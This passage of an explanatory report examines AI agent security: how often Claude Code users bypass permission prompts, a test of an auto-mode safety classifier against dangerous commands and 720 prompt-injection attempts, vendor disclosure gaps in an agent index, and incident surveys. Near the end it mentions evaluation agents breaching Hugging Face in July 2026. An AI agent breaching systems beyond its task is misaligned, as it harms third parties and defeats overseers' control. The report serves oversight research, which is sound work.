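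Many users have also set their agents to ask for permission less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Users tend to rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them seem to watch the agent work instead of approving each step. That is reasonable for code that a programmer can restore, but it doesn't help an accounting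 firm whose tax files are already gone.

In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands.

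The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default, and it benefits when agents run longer without stopping. In a related result, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, but the developer Simon Willison was cautious, writing that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem. Still, the decline over a session fits what Microsoft's testers found when they wore people down with requests, and Anthropic's logs show a similar habit in real use.

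Anthropic has a less direct measure for agents other than Claude Code. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude judged this from whatever context it could see. Software engineering accounts for nearly half the calls, and a busy agent is counted many times, so the 80% figure is not the share of deployers who use safeguards. The 73% figure includes calls where the person involved approves nearly everything.

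### What the AI Agent Index shows

A deployer that buys a finished agent depends on what the seller reveals. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They did not test the agents, but gave each company four weeks to correct its entry.

No published results from internal safety tests were found for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on testing by outsiders was found for 23. Only four had a system card (a developer's report on risks and tests) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model. Nine had documented sandboxing or similar isolation. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented way to stop them.

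A seller may have safeguards that it hasn't documented publicly. It may share test results privately with large customers, and only four companies gave substantive comments on their entries. But a small buyer like the accounting firm can't choose the better-protected of two agents if neither seller describes its protection.

The index also shows how much sellers leave to their customers. Seven of the 13 business platforms described optional guardrails but no sandboxing. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval for actions by default, but agents triggered automatically, such as by a change to a record, can run without it. The person who sets up such an agent decides whether anyone will check its work, and may well not see this as a security decision.

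### Surveys of incidents

Incident surveys produce the most dramatic numbers but are the least informative. In October 2026, IRONSCALES surveyed 501 US IT and security professionals. Cross (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes*, reports that most enterprises deploying agents had already experienced a security incident involving one. Cross gives no percentage and doesn't define "incident", so "most" could mean 51% or 90%, and an incident could be anything from stolen client files to a blocked message.

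In the headline of an earlier release, *The Trust Crisis*, IRONSCALES blames the failure of "legacy email security" for AI-powered attacks on 88% of organisations. The survey had 128 respondents, and the release also reports that 70% were willing to replace their entire set of security products. IRONSCALES has a commercial interest in both findings because it sells email security.

IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* reports that 54% of the 1,042 professionals in Check Point's survey had experienced such an incident and another 24% could not tell. The largest category mentioned, at 41%, was unauthorised use of AI. These figures depend heavily on the definition of an incident, which might include an employee pasting a paragraph into an unapproved chatbot, with no agent involved.

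Arkose Labs, which sells fraud prevention, surveyed 300 enterprise leaders, and nearly all of them expected a serious AI agent incident within a year, according to Stevenson's *97% of Enterprises Expect a Major AI Agent Security Incident*. Black Hat MEA's *AI agent incidents* reports that their organisations spent about 6% of their security budgets on agent risk. The budget figure is more informative than the forecast because it reflects a decision the organisations have already made. But 6% isn't obviously too little, since ordinary spending on logins and logging also protects agents.

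Orca, a cloud security company, examined systems directly instead of surveying people about them. It found that 29.5% of organisations using AI kept at least one AI credential in an insecure place, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Orca also found that 99.9% of AI vulnerability alerts with an available fix remained unpatched. If alerts are removed from the count once the flaw is fixed, that figure would be close to 100% however quickly people worked. It would be shocking only if it covered every alert ever raised.

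### The longer record in web security

Web applications have had an OWASP list since 2003, so practice has had more time to change. Veracode, which sells software testing, reported in 2025 that 52% of the applications it scanned had no flaws from the OWASP Top 10, up from 32% five years earlier. Its customers probably care more about security than most companies do. The rise also can't be credited to the list alone, because programming tools and customers' demands changed over the same period.

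In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in another visitor's browser. It usually happens because the site displays a user's text without escaping it, that is, without converting special characters so that the browser shows them instead of running them. Programmers once had to remember to escape text every time. Two popular frameworks made this automatic, Django in 2008 and Ruby on Rails in 2010, so a programmer using them now has to take an extra step to create the flaw. Google's engineers have reported that the flaw became rare in applications built on their own hardened frameworks. Cross-site scripting fell from first place on OWASP's list in 2007 to seventh in 2017, and OWASP merged it into another entry in 2021.

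Broken access control, by contrast, rose to first place on the list in 2021 and stayed there in 2025, having been included in some form from the start. This flaw lets people see or change things they shouldn't. A framework can't prevent it by default because each application has its own access rules, such as which accountant may open which client's file.

OWASP warned about both flaws for years, but only the one with a safe default fell in its rankings. This evidence is suggestive at best, because ranks are relative and OWASP changed its categories and methods over that time. If the pattern holds for agents, defaults should work well for requiring a login on an MCP server. They should help much less in distinguishing a reply to a client from a leak, since that depends on the firm's own business.

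### Separating a list from a default, an audit or a breach

Each possible cause should leave a different pattern in the data.

| Cause | When settings would change | Whose settings would change |
|---|---|---|
| A list | In the months after a new edition | Readers of the list, whichever product they use |
| A default | When the supplier changes it | That supplier's customers, including those who have read nothing |
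| An audit | Shortly before the assessment | Firms that face one |
| A breach | Soon afterwards | The victim, more than similar firms |

Anthropic's change of default offers a good chance to separate the effect of a vendor's default from that of a published list. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, while Enterprise customers still had to choose it for the time being. OWASP had published its new LLM list eleven days earlier, and customers on any plan could read it. If Team customers' settings changed sharply in late August and Enterprise customers' did not, the default would be the likely cause. The groups also differ in other ways, such as Enterprise administrators often controlling settings centrally, so a researcher would need to compare trends from before the change as well. Anthropic has the data needed for these comparisons.

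Even a clean result would identify only the last step. A breach might lead OWASP to add an entry to its list, and a supplier might then change a default because of that entry. To determine the list's contribution, someone would have to find out why the supplier's engineers made the change, perhaps from their design notes.

### The case for each of four answers

Lists may have most of their effect where deployers don't see it. Somebody has to recognise a flaw before a supplier can build a default against it, and cross-site scripting was on OWASP's list five years before Django escaped text automatically. Lists also shape the tests. Padilla organised his scanner's 34 modules around a top ten for MCP, and Veracode measures its pass rate against OWASP's list. If so, asking deployers whether they follow OWASP would miss most of the effect. But security experts were already warning about cross-site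 scripting in 2000, so framework developers might well have acted without a list.

Evidence from sellers' behaviour is strongest for formal standards. Staufer and colleagues found at least one compliance standard documented for 25 of the 30 agents, such as ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2, an audit report on a service company's controls. Only five had published internal safety results. Sellers evidently respond to business customers, who ask for certificates. Certificates can also spread quickly. The share of large UK businesses holding Cyber Essentials rose from 21% to 35% in a year. In a survey commissioned by Google, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) found that many organisations treat AI security as an extension of their existing privacy and governance frameworks, so an established standard can be applied to an agent without a new decision. The Alliance regards this as a failing, because those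 frameworks may miss threats specific to AI. HubSpot's agent builder illustrates the concern. It has compliance certifications and has undergone penetration testing, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results.

Vendor defaults affect people who read neither lists nor standards. With a single decision, Anthropic changed how new Claude Code sessions start on three plans, which no published guidance on agents could do. The options a vendor offers also matter. Okta's *Threat Research* finds that three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot can be authorised with a static key, though the figure doesn't show how many customers use one, and Okta sells a more secure alternative. The main evidence against relying on defaults also comes from Claude Code. Its old default was to ask before acting, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask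 again" for shell commands. Approval prompts interrupt people all day, whereas automatic escaping takes a programmer almost no effort, so a default probably lasts only if people can work with it.

Incidents can persuade people when advice has not. In the UK survey, 61% of businesses that had suffered a breach or attack took some action to prevent another, most often training staff or making other staff-related changes. Other people's incidents seem to have a weaker effect. Interviewees told the UK government that widely reported attacks had made their organisations more concerned about security, but the share of businesses training their staff stayed at 19%. Willison predicted a "challenger disaster" for coding agents in 2026, a reference to the space shuttle lost in 1986 after engineers had warned of a known weakness. A disaster on that scale might lead a whole industry to change its settings,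 which smaller incidents apparently have not done. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's evaluation agents, which Cross describes, could be used to test whether other companies respond to such incidents. Comparing their agent permissions before and after that month would show whether they made changes.
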